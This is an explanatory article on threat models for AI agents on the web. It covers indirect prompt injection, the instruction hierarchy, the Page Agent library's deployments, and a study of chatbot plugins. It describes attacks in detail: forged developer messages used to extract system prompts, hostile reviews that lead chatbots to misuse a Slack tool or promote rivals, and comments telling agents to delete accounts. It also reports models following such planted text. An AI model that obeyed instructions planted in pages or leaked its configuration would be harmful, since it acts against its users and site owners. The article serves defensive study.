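# Threat models for AI agents on the web, from a site's own agent to one that browses any page

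## How AI agents read web pages, and who can write on them

An AI agent on the web is a program that follows links, fills in forms, and makes bookings and purchases for someone. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads the pages and chooses each action. *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* (Onofri, 2025) gives the example of looking up Barcelona's public holidays on the Catalan government's site, then logging in to the staff system at work and entering the dates. A person can do this by hand, and a programmer can write a script for those two sites. An AI agent needs only a one-sentence request, because the model can navigate pages that nobody prepared for it.

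The same ability makes the agent easy to mislead, because the model reads whatever text is on a page, and some of it may come from people who want the agent to do something its user never asked for. An attacker can write text that the agent will treat as an instruction and place it in content the agent reads, which security researchers call *indirect prompt injection*. The attacker's gain depends largely on where the agent runs. An *embedded agent* is one that a site's developers build into their own pages. A *browsing agent* acts for a user on sites that the agent's developers do not own, often while the user is logged in to several of them.

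### What a threat model states

A threat model describes what a system must protect, who might attack it, what the attacker can do, and what the defenders assume. Onofri, who leads security work at the web standards body W3C, builds one from four questions that Adam Shostack proposed in 2014: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job.

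The threat model in *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending browsing agents, covers two harms: private data reaching someone who should not have it, and consequential actions, such as a purchase, under the user's account. The attacker controls some web content and can get it in front of the agent by running a site, posting text or images on a trusted site as an ordinary user, or controlling an advert inside a trusted page. The paper assumes that the user, the browser, the model's provider and the program code around the model (the *harness*) are honest. It also assumes that the user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and has accounts only on those sites. It excludes attacks on the browser software itself because older defences deal with them.

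These assumptions matter a lot. If someone once opened an account at a small shop that is not on the list, the SPIDES scheme treats their data there as public. By contrast, Zverev and colleagues assume the worst case for the model, in which the attacker can choose its answer outright whenever untrusted text has reached it. Real models are seldom that easy to control, but any protection that remains under this assumption must come from the harness, so it holds no matter which model is running.

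### One step of an agent

A browsing agent works in a loop. The browser stores each page as a *DOM* (Document Object Model), a tree of elements such as headings, paragraphs, links and buttons, which it uses to display the page. The harness converts this tree, or the simplified version that browsers make for screen readers, into text and numbers each element. It sends this text to the model along with the developer's instructions, the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with an action on a numbered element, such as clicking element 12 or typing "Barcelona" into element 7. The harness performs the action in the browser and captures the changed page. The loop repeats until the task is complete or the agent needs something from the user. Some agents send the model a screenshot instead, and the model returns the coordinates to click.

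Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that converting a page to text loses information. In a browser, an element's type and source determine what it can do. A link navigates and a form submits its fields, while a paragraph does neither. Once the harness has converted the page, an advert and the shop's own checkout button are both just words, and a paragraph can still cause a request if its wording persuades the agent to make one. Security engineers call a program in that position a *confused deputy*, because it holds authority that an outsider lacks and the outsider gets it to use that authority on their behalf.

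Other systems have also confused data with commands, and engineers usually found a fix. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Signaling System 7, which became standard in the 1980s, stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Programmers use a similar separation to prevent SQL injection, in which text an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries keep the command apart from the values that visitors supply.

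In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a cure like the one for SQL injection. A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one, without separating instructions from data. For example, if a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, an applicant with no access to the system can add a line to their CV that is addressed to the model and hidden from human readers. The model may then approve the applicant because of that line.

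David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and wants designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The post also cites a rule of thumb, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent an agent that had read a stranger's product review from buying the product, because the stranger could not buy it on the user's account.

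### The instruction hierarchy

Chat models receive their input in messages labelled as coming from the developer, the user, or a tool such as web search. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models often gave all of these the same priority, as if a computer ran every program with full privileges. They proposed training models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the developer's message outranks the user's and both outrank retrieved content.

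A model should follow a lower-ranked message that fits the purpose of the higher-ranked ones, and ignore one that conflicts with them or is unrelated to them. For example, if a developer has set up a car-sales assistant and a user asks it to answer in Spanish, the model should comply. To teach compliance, Wallace and colleagues split requests into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. To teach resistance to hostile pages, they had a second model plant instructions in search results and trained the main model to give the answer it would have given without them.

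The scheme doesn't fit web pages well. A link that tells the reader to click for a basketball score is, strictly, an instruction from a stranger, but an agent whose user wants the score should follow it. Wallace and colleagues give a nearly identical example of a harmless instruction, yet in their training data they treated every instruction found while browsing as one to ignore.

The ranking has since gained a level. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool, where the system level belongs to OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives tool outputs no authority by default, so a model must treat any instructions in them as information. But a user can give them authority. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature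 usually wants it to follow the project's README file. In doubtful cases, the model should consider how relevant the instruction is and how much trust its source deserves (a random web page deserves none). If following the instruction could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user first.

All of this depends on training, which only makes a behavior more or less likely. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for people who build on its browser, warns agent builders that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model.

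The hierarchy also settles only whether a text may give orders, not whether it is true. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave, Askell and Carlsmith use the word *principals* for those whose instructions count: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the users. Claude should give weight to other people's interests, but those people have no right to instruct it. A commentary, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, calls for the document to include two separate rules, one against following instructions from anyone but a principal and one against believing information from a source that has not earned trust.

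A source's accuracy often doesn't match its authority to instruct an agent. A railway's timetable page may be accurate to the minute, but it shouldn't determine which ticket a browsing agent buys. A user who gives the wrong date for a trip is mistaken but still has the right to give instructions. An agent that obeys only its user may still buy a bad kettle because it believes a fake review. Ranking instructions doesn't prevent this, because the review contains none.

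### A bank, a stranger and the same-origin policy

Browsers restricted one site's access to another's data long before AI agents existed. Suppose a user logs in to a bank in one tab and opens a stranger's page in another. The bank's server gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser attaches to every later request to the bank. While the server accepts the cookie, the browser can act as the user there. This logged-in state is called a *session*. The browser distinguishes the two pages by *origin*, the combination of scheme (usually https), host name and port number. Its *same-origin policy* stops scripts from one origin reading another origin's data, so the stranger's script cannot read the balance from the DOM of the bank's page.

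The stranger might try to display the bank's page inside their own using an *iframe*, a page displayed inside another page. If the bank allows this, the user may see their balance there, but the stranger's script still cannot read it. The rule also protects the bank if it lets an advertiser fill an iframe on the bank's own pages.

But the policy governs scripts. It never stopped users from reading a balance in one tab and typing it into another, and a browsing agent can act as the user does. If it can use both tabs and mistakes the stranger's text for an instruction, it can copy the balance into a form on the stranger's page without any script crossing the boundary.

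Zverev and colleagues think that holding agents to the same-origin policy is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent data leaks. Some legitimate tasks require moving data across origins, such as collecting laptop specifications from several retailers in a note-taking app. An agent can also leak data within one origin, for instance by posting private account details in a public comment on the same site.

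Iqbal notes that other browser safeguards rely on a person to perform each action and see each page. For example, a browser waits for a click before a page may open a pop-up, asks the user before a site may use the camera, and shows whose site it is in the address bar. Agent developers can restore some of this protection with *user confirmation*, in which the agent pauses to ask the user to approve an action.

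### Four kinds of author on one shop page

A page's origin is a limited guide for agents because one page can have several authors. An ordinary shop page has at least four kinds of author, and *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) turns this division into formal labels for page content.

| Author | What they write | What they need in order to write it | Origin the browser sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's developers | Menus, delivery terms, the buy button | Access to the site's code | The shop's |
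| Customers | Reviews, questions, display names | An account, perhaps a purchase | The shop's |
| Marketplace sellers | Titles and descriptions of their goods | A seller's account | The shop's |
| Outside advertisers | Banners, sponsored placements | Payment for the space | Their own inside an iframe; the shop's if a script writes the advert into the page |

The *page owner*, the person or organisation that runs the site and controls its code, can vouch for the developers' part. Everything else on the page is *third-party content*. Most of it shares an origin with the buy button, so a browser that sorts the page by origin would present a customer's review to the agent as the shop's own words. The shop's filters don't solve this problem either. A careful shop strips program code out of reviews, because a script hidden in one would run with the shop's powers (*cross-site scripting*), but the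 filter lets ordinary English sentences through, as it should for human readers.

According to figures cited by Iqbal, 92% of pages contain third-party material, and the median site in the top thousand has 66 third parties. These third parties bring in others, and about half of websites show content that they did not load themselves. Even an honest page owner may therefore be unable to list everyone who writes on the page.

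Iqbal's defence, like many others, assumes that the page owner does not attack the agent, though others who write on the page may. This is the *honest-owner assumption*. Zverev and colleagues make it only for sites on the user's list. The assumption is reasonable for a shop that has installed its own agent, but risky for an agent that may open any page, since some pages belong to fraudsters.

### Where the agent runs

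An embedded agent has the narrowest reach. It runs as part of the page, so the same-origin policy limits it to that site's data, just as it limits the page's other scripts. A misled agent can do roughly what the visitor could do there in the current session. Its developers also control the site and can find out which parts of a page strangers wrote. Guidance from Chrome for Developers also covers an agent that sits in an iframe from another company's origin. In that case, the browser separates the agent from the page, and the agent depends on what the site chooses to pass to it.

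Site chatbots answer visitors' questions, and some can also call tools, for example to look up an order. A shop's chatbot may draw on the shop's own product descriptions and on customer reviews. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two adversaries. In direct prompt injection, the visitor types the hostile text, and the business that runs the chatbot is the potential victim. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text comes from an outside source, such as a review, and the visitor may be a victim. Kaya and colleagues treat the model's provider and the application's developer as trusted in both cases.

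Browsing agents can work on many more sites than a site's own agent can. Some are browser extensions, add-ons that can read and change pages on many sites with the user's permission. Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome is an example. Others are built into the browser, as Perplexity did with Comet and Google did with Gemini in Chrome. Both kinds are called *agentic browsers*. Both can work inside the user's existing sessions, on pages whose owners have made no commitments to the agent's developers. A company that builds an agent into its own browser also controls the browser, so it can enforce limits there that an extension's developer would have to request from the browser's maker.

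Iqbal also describes frameworks such as Browser Use, which control an ordinary browser from outside. A developer can start the browser with an empty profile that has no logged-in accounts, so a misled agent has far less to give away.

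## Page Agent, an agent that developers build into their own site

Page Agent is an open-source JavaScript library that puts an AI agent inside a web page. When a site's developers add the script, visitors get a panel where they can type a request, such as moving a delivery to Friday. The agent then carries out the request using the site's menus and forms. Its creator, Simon, works at the Chinese technology company Alibaba and has developed it since September 2025, according to Repo Explainer's *PageAgent Puts an AI Copilot Inside Every Web Page*, a walkthrough of the code. Alibaba publishes the project under its own name. By July 2026 it had about 25,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the software directory DEV.co.

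### How the script reads and clicks

Simon adapted Browser Use's code for reading pages, but Page Agent runs as a script in the page itself. It follows the usual agent loop, which he explained in *Show HN*, a March 2026 thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The script reduces the live page to what he calls its "semantic essentials", numbers the interactive elements, sends this text to a language model, and simulates the mouse or keyboard events that the model chooses. It takes no screenshots, so a text-only model is enough.

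The model can also choose from a dropdown list, scroll, wait, ask the user a question or declare the task finished. Before each action, it writes a short assessment of the previous step and a goal for the next. According to Repo Explainer, a task could run for up to 40 steps by default in March.

The in-page version skips iframes, canvas drawings and the shadow DOM (parts of a page that a component keeps apart from the main tree). Simon thought it impractical to work around the security of browsers and websites to reach them. Skipping iframes also protects the agent from adverts inside them, but text from customers, or from adverts that a script writes straight into the page, can still reach it. Stripping the page may remove some of what customers write, but nobody in the thread suggested relying on that, and the script keeps elements such as a display name that links to a profile.

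### Whose privileges the agent has

Page Agent has no login of its own and uses the visitor's session. It clicks in the visitor's browser, so its requests reach the site's server with the visitor's cookies. On a shop's site, it can see the customer's orders and change the customer's delivery address. The server still applies its usual checks, so the agent can't open another customer's orders.

One commenter in the thread considered this a feature, because the agent "can't escalate beyond what a human clicking around could do". That is true, and it keeps the possible damage fairly small when the user is a shop's customer. But the limit depends on who is logged in, and whoever wrote the text on the page may have far fewer privileges than that user.

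Alibaba's *Page Agent* GitHub page suggests using the agent in customer databases and admin systems, where staff with wide access often read text from outsiders. Suppose a support worker opens a customer's complaint in an admin panel that has Page Agent built in. The worker can issue refunds and look up every customer's address, but the customer can do neither. If the complaint misleads the agent, the customer can in effect act through the worker's account. Under the rule of thumb that David C cites, the agent's privileges would drop to the customer's as soon as it read the complaint, but because Page Agent inherits the worker's session, they stay at the worker's level.

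### The case for pages you own

Another commenter asked how to keep such an agent safe without limiting what it can do. Simon answered that every agent faces this problem, but that Page Agent differs because developers can embed it in their own pages. He called the risk there "pretty manageable" with proper system instructions and lists of allowed and forbidden elements, but "definitely higher" on pages that the developers don't control.

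This position is reasonable because a shop's developers only have to know their own pages, whereas the makers of a browsing agent have to prepare for every page on the web. The developers know which button closes an account and which one opens the size guide, so they can forbid the first without inconveniencing customers. They know where customers' text appears and can leave the agent off those pages. When they redesign a page, they can test the agent on it before release. It is also safe to assume here that the site's owner is honest, because a shop that wanted to cheat its visitors could change its own code without having to fool an agent.

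Of the two controls that Simon named, the element lists are stronger because they are ordinary program code. The model picks elements by number, so if a forbidden button never gets a number, no text on the page can make the agent click it. Alibaba's documentation for the package, *page-agent*, includes both lists among the settings of version 1.0.0, released on 19 January 2026.

System instructions are text that the model reads along with the page. Developers can write them for the whole site or for a single page. A typical instruction might tell the agent never to submit a payment form on its own. This example comes from an article about the project on the news site MarkTechPost, reposted by gmagazine, which describes such rules as persuasive guides rather than guarantees. A model doesn't separate instructions from data, as David C explains, so developers can't rely on these rules the way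 they can rely on an agent being unable to click a button that isn't there.

The lists have gaps too, because they control which elements the agent can use but not what it uses them for. A support worker's agent is of little use if it can't type into the reply box. If it can, it may send one customer's details to another, the kind of single-origin leak that Zverev and colleagues warn about. The lists also offer little protection if developers turn on an experimental tool that lets the model run its own JavaScript, since code can often do directly what a forbidden button does. Alibaba leaves this tool off by default, and Repo Explainer names it as a way for untrusted content to do harm.

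The commenter who defended session inheritance proposed a tighter limit. The site would declare a short list of operations, and the agent would call those instead of clicking around the interface. An operation for issuing refunds could then contain its own checks, such as a maximum amount. This takes more work than adding a script, and much of Page Agent's appeal is that it works on an existing interface. (WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, would give sites a common way to declare such operations.)

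### A customer's comment and a tampered script

The same commenter called prompt injection "the harder unsolved problem". In their example, another user posts a comment with instructions for the agent to delete the visitor's account. That user needs only permission to post on the site.

The commenter wanted sites to clean such text the way email programs strip active content from messages. That would be harder, because an email program can recognise a script by its syntax, while a sentence addressed to an agent may look much like any other sentence in a review.

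Simon's lists do deal with this comment. If the developers have put the delete button on the forbidden list, the agent cannot press it, whatever it has read. But a comment could also ask for something the agent is allowed to do, such as changing a delivery address, and then only the system instructions and the model's training could stop it. So "pretty manageable" seems fair for a few drastic actions that developers can name in advance, but it is harder to defend for the everyday actions that make the agent worth installing. The risk depends largely on how often agents on real sites read text from customers, which Kaya and colleagues have measured for chatbots.

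A different commenter argued that Page Agent can do anything the logged-in user can, and that another package on the page could override its functions and send the user's security tokens elsewhere. Simon replied that Page Agent has the same privileges as any other JavaScript on the page "and nothing more". He said the worry applies equally to every third-party script, package and browser extension that runs there.

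A hostile script in a shop's page can already read the page and send requests as the visitor, so hijacking Page Agent would add little to what the script can do. Many sites hide the session cookie from scripts, and Page Agent can't read a hidden cookie either.

Installing the agent gives attackers more to steal, including whatever the visitor types into the panel. They may also be able to steal the site's API key, the password for its paid language model account. Nous Research's *Page Agent*, a guide from an AI company that makes its own agent, warns that any key a developer gives the library ends up in code that every visitor downloads. Simon gave similar advice in the thread, saying that a site should send the model's traffic through its own server and check there who is making each request. A site that loads the script from a public host must also trust that host and everyone who can publish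 a new version of the package.

However, the reply about equal privileges doesn't answer the objection about comments. A shop's analytics script has the same privileges as Page Agent, but the text of a review can't direct what the script does. Page Agent's next action comes from a model whose input includes the review, so a customer who could never get a script past the shop's filter may get a similar result with a sentence.

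### One code base, four deployments

In Simon's argument, the agent runs on a page whose developers chose to install it, but the same code also runs in other places.

| Deployment | Who installs it | Sessions within reach | Who writes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-page library | The site's developers | The visitor's session on that site | The visitor |
| Bookmarklet | The user | The user's session on the open page's site | The user |
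| Browser extension | The user | The user's sessions on any site | The user, or a page that the user has approved |
| Server for outside agents | The user, who also needs the extension | The user's sessions on any site | Another AI agent |

#### The bookmarklet

Simon offered a bookmarklet as an easy way to try the library. A bookmarklet is a browser bookmark that contains code instead of an address. Clicking this one inserts Page Agent into the open page, unless the site is configured to block scripts from elsewhere.

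Simon's argument depends on the site's developers, who now play no part. Nobody has written instructions for the site or listed its dangerous buttons. In a webmail account, for example, anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the agent by sending an email, and the user's session lets the agent send and delete messages.

The assumption that the site's owner is honest also fails, since the user may click the bookmark on a fraudster's page, but the harm is limited. The same-origin policy still confines the script, and following a link to another site unloads it along with the page. A fraudster already controls everything on their own page, so they gain little from misleading an agent that can't leave it, apart from seeing what the user types into the panel. The danger is greater on honest sites where many people can post content.

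The user also has to trust whoever runs the model. The ready-made bookmarklet sends the page's text to a free test model on Alibaba's cloud. One commenter noted that this means servers in mainland China and asked for a European alternative. Simon replied that the test model is only for trying out the software, and that the library sends data only to the model provider that its user configures. Still, an employee who clicks the bookmark on an internal company page sends that page's text to a provider the company did not choose.

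#### The extension

The extension, *Page Agent Ext*, lets the agent work in several tabs, and the same-origin policy no longer confines it. The agent can read a stranger's page in one tab and then act in the user's session in another, as in the earlier bank example. The Chrome Web Store showed 10,000 users for version 1.8.2 of the extension, from May 2026.

Web pages can call the extension too. Simon describes this as a bridge that lets a web app with Page Agent inside control the entire browser if the user authorises it. He accepts that the extension is riskier because it has more privileges, so only pages the user has explicitly approved can call it. He also asked for more people to review its security.

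A user who approves a page is trusting its owner, but the owner can't vouch for everyone who posts there. Suppose a user approves a shop's page and a review on it misleads the shop's agent. Without the extension, the damage would be limited to the shop, but the extension lets the agent pass a task to software that can open the user's email.

The objection about tampering is also stronger for the extension. An extension generally can't identify which script on a page sent it a message, so approving a page may amount to approving every script on it. Simon replied that Page Agent gives a hostile script nothing it doesn't already have, but the extension might give a script on an approved page access to the rest of the browser.

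#### The server for outside agents

The project also includes a beta server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which AI applications call outside tools. The server lets a program such as Claude Desktop use the browser through the extension. Pkg Stats' *weby-agent-mcp* documents a copy published under another name. The outside program starts a small server on the user's computer, the server opens a page in the browser, and that page prompts the extension to open a tab that receives tasks. The outside program has only three commands: run a task that it describes in words, check the status, and stop.

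In the other deployments, a person usually types the task, so the agent has good reason to treat it as what the user wants. Here another model writes the task, possibly after reading a stranger's email or document. Text that misled that model may then reach Page Agent as its task, which the agent is supposed to obey under an instruction hierarchy. The user may not notice, because even a program that asks for approval before each command would show them only a one-sentence task, not the clicks that follow.

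### Masking and confirmation in the current documentation

The later deployments lack the site's own precautions, so they depend more on what Page Agent itself provides. Alibaba's documentation describes an optional data-masking setting, which lets developers write a function that changes the page's text before the model receives it. The function can, for example, blank out card numbers so that the model's provider never sees them. The setting does nothing until someone writes the function.

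To cut out customers' reviews, the same function would have to recognise them by their wording or their place in the text, because it receives the page as a single piece of text. As Iqbal notes, the conversion to text discards each element's type and source.

User confirmation is the weakest part. In March, Simon said he was working on a feature that would let users step in before sensitive actions. The documentation for version 1.1.0 had already advertised an interface with a "Human in the loop". The feature list in Alibaba's *Page Agent*, the project's description for the later version 1.12.4, includes neither that line nor an approval step. gmagazine reports that the agent can show each critical action for approval before running it, but the release notes for version 1.0.0 list no such feature.

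Those notes do list a tool with which the agent can ask the user for clarification. The model decides when to call it, and may not call it if it has mistaken a stranger's text for a clear instruction. Developers can also run their own code before each step, but this code receives the agent and the step number, not a proposed click that a user could approve or refuse. While a task runs, an overlay blocks the user's clicks on the page by default, although the panel shows what the agent is doing.

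A site that wants confirmation for refunds will probably have to build that step itself. gmagazine advises developers to keep checks on the server for sensitive actions. These catch some mistakes, such as a refund larger than the original order. But the server receives the same request whether the support worker or a misled agent pressed the button, so it can't detect a valid refund that the worker never intended. To stop such a refund, the site has to ask for something the agent can't supply, such as a code from the worker's phone.

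## Website chatbots and customer text on a company's own pages

Simon's case for Page Agent is that developers know their own pages, including where customers can write on them. That knowledge helps only if the software that feeds the model keeps customers' text separate from the owner's. Kaya and colleagues checked whether the software does this in customer-service chatbots, which are far more widespread than agents like Page Agent.

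The study covers chatbot plugins, ready-made packages that connect a site to a commercial language model. The site's owner can set one up with little programming by writing or choosing instructions and pointing the plugin at the site's pages. Most buyers are small organisations. Kaya and colleagues left out enterprise products such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they consider less prone to these problems, so their figures apply to the cheaper end of the market.

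### Finding the sites and testing the plugins

The study covered 17 plugins, seven for the publishing system WordPress and ten that work on any site. Each plugin leaves a marker in a page's HTML, so the researchers could search for the markers in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. They found markers on 10,417 sites in the August 2024 archive and 17,474 in the April 2025 archive. Most of the sites are obscure, but some belong to local governments, universities and international airports.

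A site can have a marker but no working chatbot. Kaya and colleagues visited 200 of the sites and found a chatbot that answered on 125. The others often failed because the owner had run out of credit with the model's provider. If that sample is typical, the August list contained about 6,500 working chatbots.

The team did most of the security testing on a private WordPress site filled with product pages copied from popular shops. There they could watch the traffic between browser and plugin and post hostile text without affecting anyone. On live sites they posted nothing and only talked to the chatbots, sometimes with altered conversation histories.

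### Histories that the visitor could rewrite

A chatbot needs the earlier messages to make sense of the latest one, so the plugin must store them. Eight of the 17 plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, had the visitor's browser send the history with each new message and accepted it without checking. A visitor could therefore change what the chatbot had supposedly said earlier. In seven of the eight, the visitor could also add messages labeled as coming from the developer.

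Letting a visitor write messages under the developer's name defeats the instruction hierarchy. According to Kaya and colleagues, the training examples show users trying to override the developer only in messages labeled as the user's, so the training did not cover forged labels.

To measure the effect of forged messages, researchers tested 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. They asked each chatbot for its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which models usually don't reveal. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, and a request backed by a forged message worked on about 55%. Across all attempts, 219 chatbots revealed their prompts. Few of the prompts contained secrets, since 76% closely followed a published template, but they showed how real owners configure their chatbots. Nearly all included an instruction to refuse questions outside the chatbot's job.

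The team then simulated a chatbot for a water bottle shop and ran it on 11 models, ten times in each condition. One attacker wanted the chatbot to write code, which is useless to the shop but adds to its bill from the model's provider. Another wanted it to misuse a tool that notifies staff through the messaging service Slack, by sending a link of the attacker's choice to a channel the whole company reads. The table gives the average *attack success rate*, the share of test attacks that made the chatbot do what the attacker wanted.

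| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Forged developer message (OpenAI models only) | Forged chatbot message | Visitor's own message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get program code | Lax | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| Get program code | Hardened: no tasks outside the role | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Get program code | Hardened, with coding banned by name | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Lax | 30% | 48% | 37% |
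| Misuse the Slack tool | Hardened: no tasks outside the role | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Hardened, with coding banned by name | 60% | 71% | 37% |

Kaya and colleagues report that attempts to get chatbots to do unauthorised tasks, such as coding, succeed 25–100% of the time when a plugin lets visitors forge message roles and 0–25% when it doesn't. Overall, they find that forged histories make attacks three to eight times as successful. Results varied widely between models. With the lax prompt and no forgery, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the code in all ten runs, while nine of the other ten models never did.

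Stricter system prompts clearly helped against the coding request but did not protect the Slack tool. The likely reason is that a hardened prompt restricts the chatbot to its job. Writing code is outside that job, so the model has a rule to apply. But the developer has told the chatbot to send notifications when certain topics come up. The attacker changes only the channel and the content of the notification, and the hardened prompt has no rule about either. Kaya and colleagues conclude that protecting the chatbot's role and protecting its tools are largely separate problems.

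In the forged-developer column, tool misuse rose from 30% to 60% as the prompt became stricter. This result comes from only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so it is weak evidence that stricter prompts increase misuse.

### Reviews in the chatbot's reference material

An attacker can exploit the other weakness without tampering with requests. Fifteen of the plugins can collect text from the owner's site for the chatbot to use. They strip out the HTML and keep all visible text, so customer reviews are saved alongside the shop's product descriptions. Many repeat the collection on a schedule. When a visitor asks about a product, most plugins search the saved text and add the best-matching passages to the model's input, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

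A hostile review can keep misleading the chatbot across conversations until someone removes it. The owner may struggle to find it, because the dashboards of 13 of the 15 plugins don't show which passages the model received.

Most plugins also gave this text more authority than it should have. Only one of the 15 plugins put it under the tool label, the lowest in the instruction hierarchy. Seven put it under the system label, which gave a stranger's review the same authority as the shop's own instructions.

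To see how often customers' text reaches real chatbots, Kaya and colleagues picked 100 online shops at random from those with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. The team asked those 36 chatbots about complaints by particular customers, and 13 answered with details from the reviews.

The 13% in the study's abstract is therefore a share of all the sampled shops. Among shops that display reviews, the share is 36%. Both figures are probably low, because the team asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots declined to discuss customers. The figures measure only whether a customer's words had reached the model. Nobody tested whether a hostile review on those sites would have changed what the chatbot did.

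In the simulated shop, a review was written to make the chatbot search the web for a rival brand and show the results to a visitor who had asked about one of the shop's own bottles. When the retrieved text carried the tool label, the attack worked in 6–13% of runs on average, depending on the system prompt and on whether tags marked the text as data. When the plugin appended the text to the system prompt, as at least three real plugins do, it worked in 28–41%.

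In that arrangement, some of the more capable models did worst. Claude Sonnet 4 complied in at least seven of ten runs in every variant, while the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 never did. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at following additional instructions in a system prompt, which is a weakness when a customer wrote some of those instructions.

### How far the figures still apply

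The 11 models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from OpenAI; Claude Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic; and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google. All three companies have since released newer generations, so the percentages for particular models describe older systems. The gap between conditions should last longer, because it comes from how a plugin assembles the model's input. There appears to be no newer count of sites. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a November paper on chatbots that manipulate shoppers, still cites Kaya and colleagues' count.

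Newer models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 71.4% for undefended chatbots, across three models and five kinds of attack. Adding three layers that screen the input, limit the authority of each piece of text and check the output reduced the rate to 11.3%, which is still high for a chatbot that talks to thousands of strangers. The attacks differ from those on the simulated bottle shop, so the 71.4% doesn't mean that models have become worse at resisting them.

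A test directly relevant to customers' text, reported in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), used a consumer shopping assistant running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a sentence that a seller might write to promote a more expensive product. When the user pasted the sentence into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials and recommended the cheaper item. When the assistant fetched a listing containing the same sentence, the assistant followed it. The paper concludes that the assistant's filter covers what the user types but not the pages it retrieves.

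The sentence, like a fake review of a kettle, contained no instruction, so an instruction hierarchy had nothing to rank. The trials were few, and this assistant reads other companies' pages, but a site's own chatbot can have the same gap. *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (2026), a case study of a chatbot platform, includes guard rules that check whether "the user's input" contains an attempt at manipulation. Rules with that wording are better suited to detecting manipulation in a visitor's message than in a review.

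In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for known phrases meant to redirect an AI system. They confirmed 12,075 cases on 285 hosts. Site operators had written 80.6% of these, often to keep crawlers from reusing their content. Another 17.6% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and only 1.8% were in user posts such as comments.

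So customers rarely seem to attack chatbots through public comments, though the search would have missed unfamiliar phrasing, most other languages and anything behind a login. Customer-support agents were the main targets of text meant to extract secrets or trigger commands, but Khodayari and colleagues found fewer than 200 such cases even after adding two more data sources.

They also gave 13 models 100 of the texts they had found, inside the original pages, and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the planted text in 3.9% of runs when the page arrived as plain text, and in 1.1% when it arrived as a snapshot that kept the page's structure. Small models followed it in 8% of plain-text runs. The plugins' collectors produce plain text, so they discard clues that would help a model notice that something is out of place.

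These rates are far lower than those in the simulated shop, partly because real-world authors mostly reuse a few old formulas. In a side experiment, Kaya and colleagues found that the best-known formula was the least effective of the styles they tried, probably because models have been trained to resist it. A low rate for these formulas is therefore weak evidence of how often a reviewer would succeed with text written for one particular chatbot.

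### Repairs, and what the vendors did

An ordinary fix for unchecked histories is to store the conversation on the server. A plugin can also attach a digital signature to each genuine message and refuse any message without a valid one.

The signature has to cover the whole conversation history. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes a chatbot run by the train operator Eurostar, whose server checked only the signature on the newest message. A tester from the security firm Pen Test Partners could change the earlier messages and get the chatbot to reveal its instructions. Eurostar fixed the flaws, though the firm's first report went unanswered for weeks. The case suggests that large companies, which the plugin study left out, can make the same mistake.

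Kaya and colleagues built UGCBuster (UGC stands for user-generated content) to find customers' text on a page. Reviews usually sit together in a few containers in the page's HTML, so the tool groups text by its position in the element tree. It then uses a language model to identify which groups look like customers' writing, based on signs such as usernames and dates. The site's owner can leave those containers out of the chatbot's reference material. On 30 pages from ten shops, the tool found the right containers with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page. Because it works on the HTML, it still has the structure that Page Agent's masking function lacks.

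The study's other defence hardens each tool's instructions by having a language model rewrite them to include rules, such as using only the channel that the developer configured. This cut attack success by 40–75% in repeat runs, which supports the view that the tools had lacked rules of their own. However, the model may still break these rules. For the Slack tool, a developer could instead fix the channel in program code so that the model cannot choose it. The conference reviewers who accepted the study noted that nobody knows how well either defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

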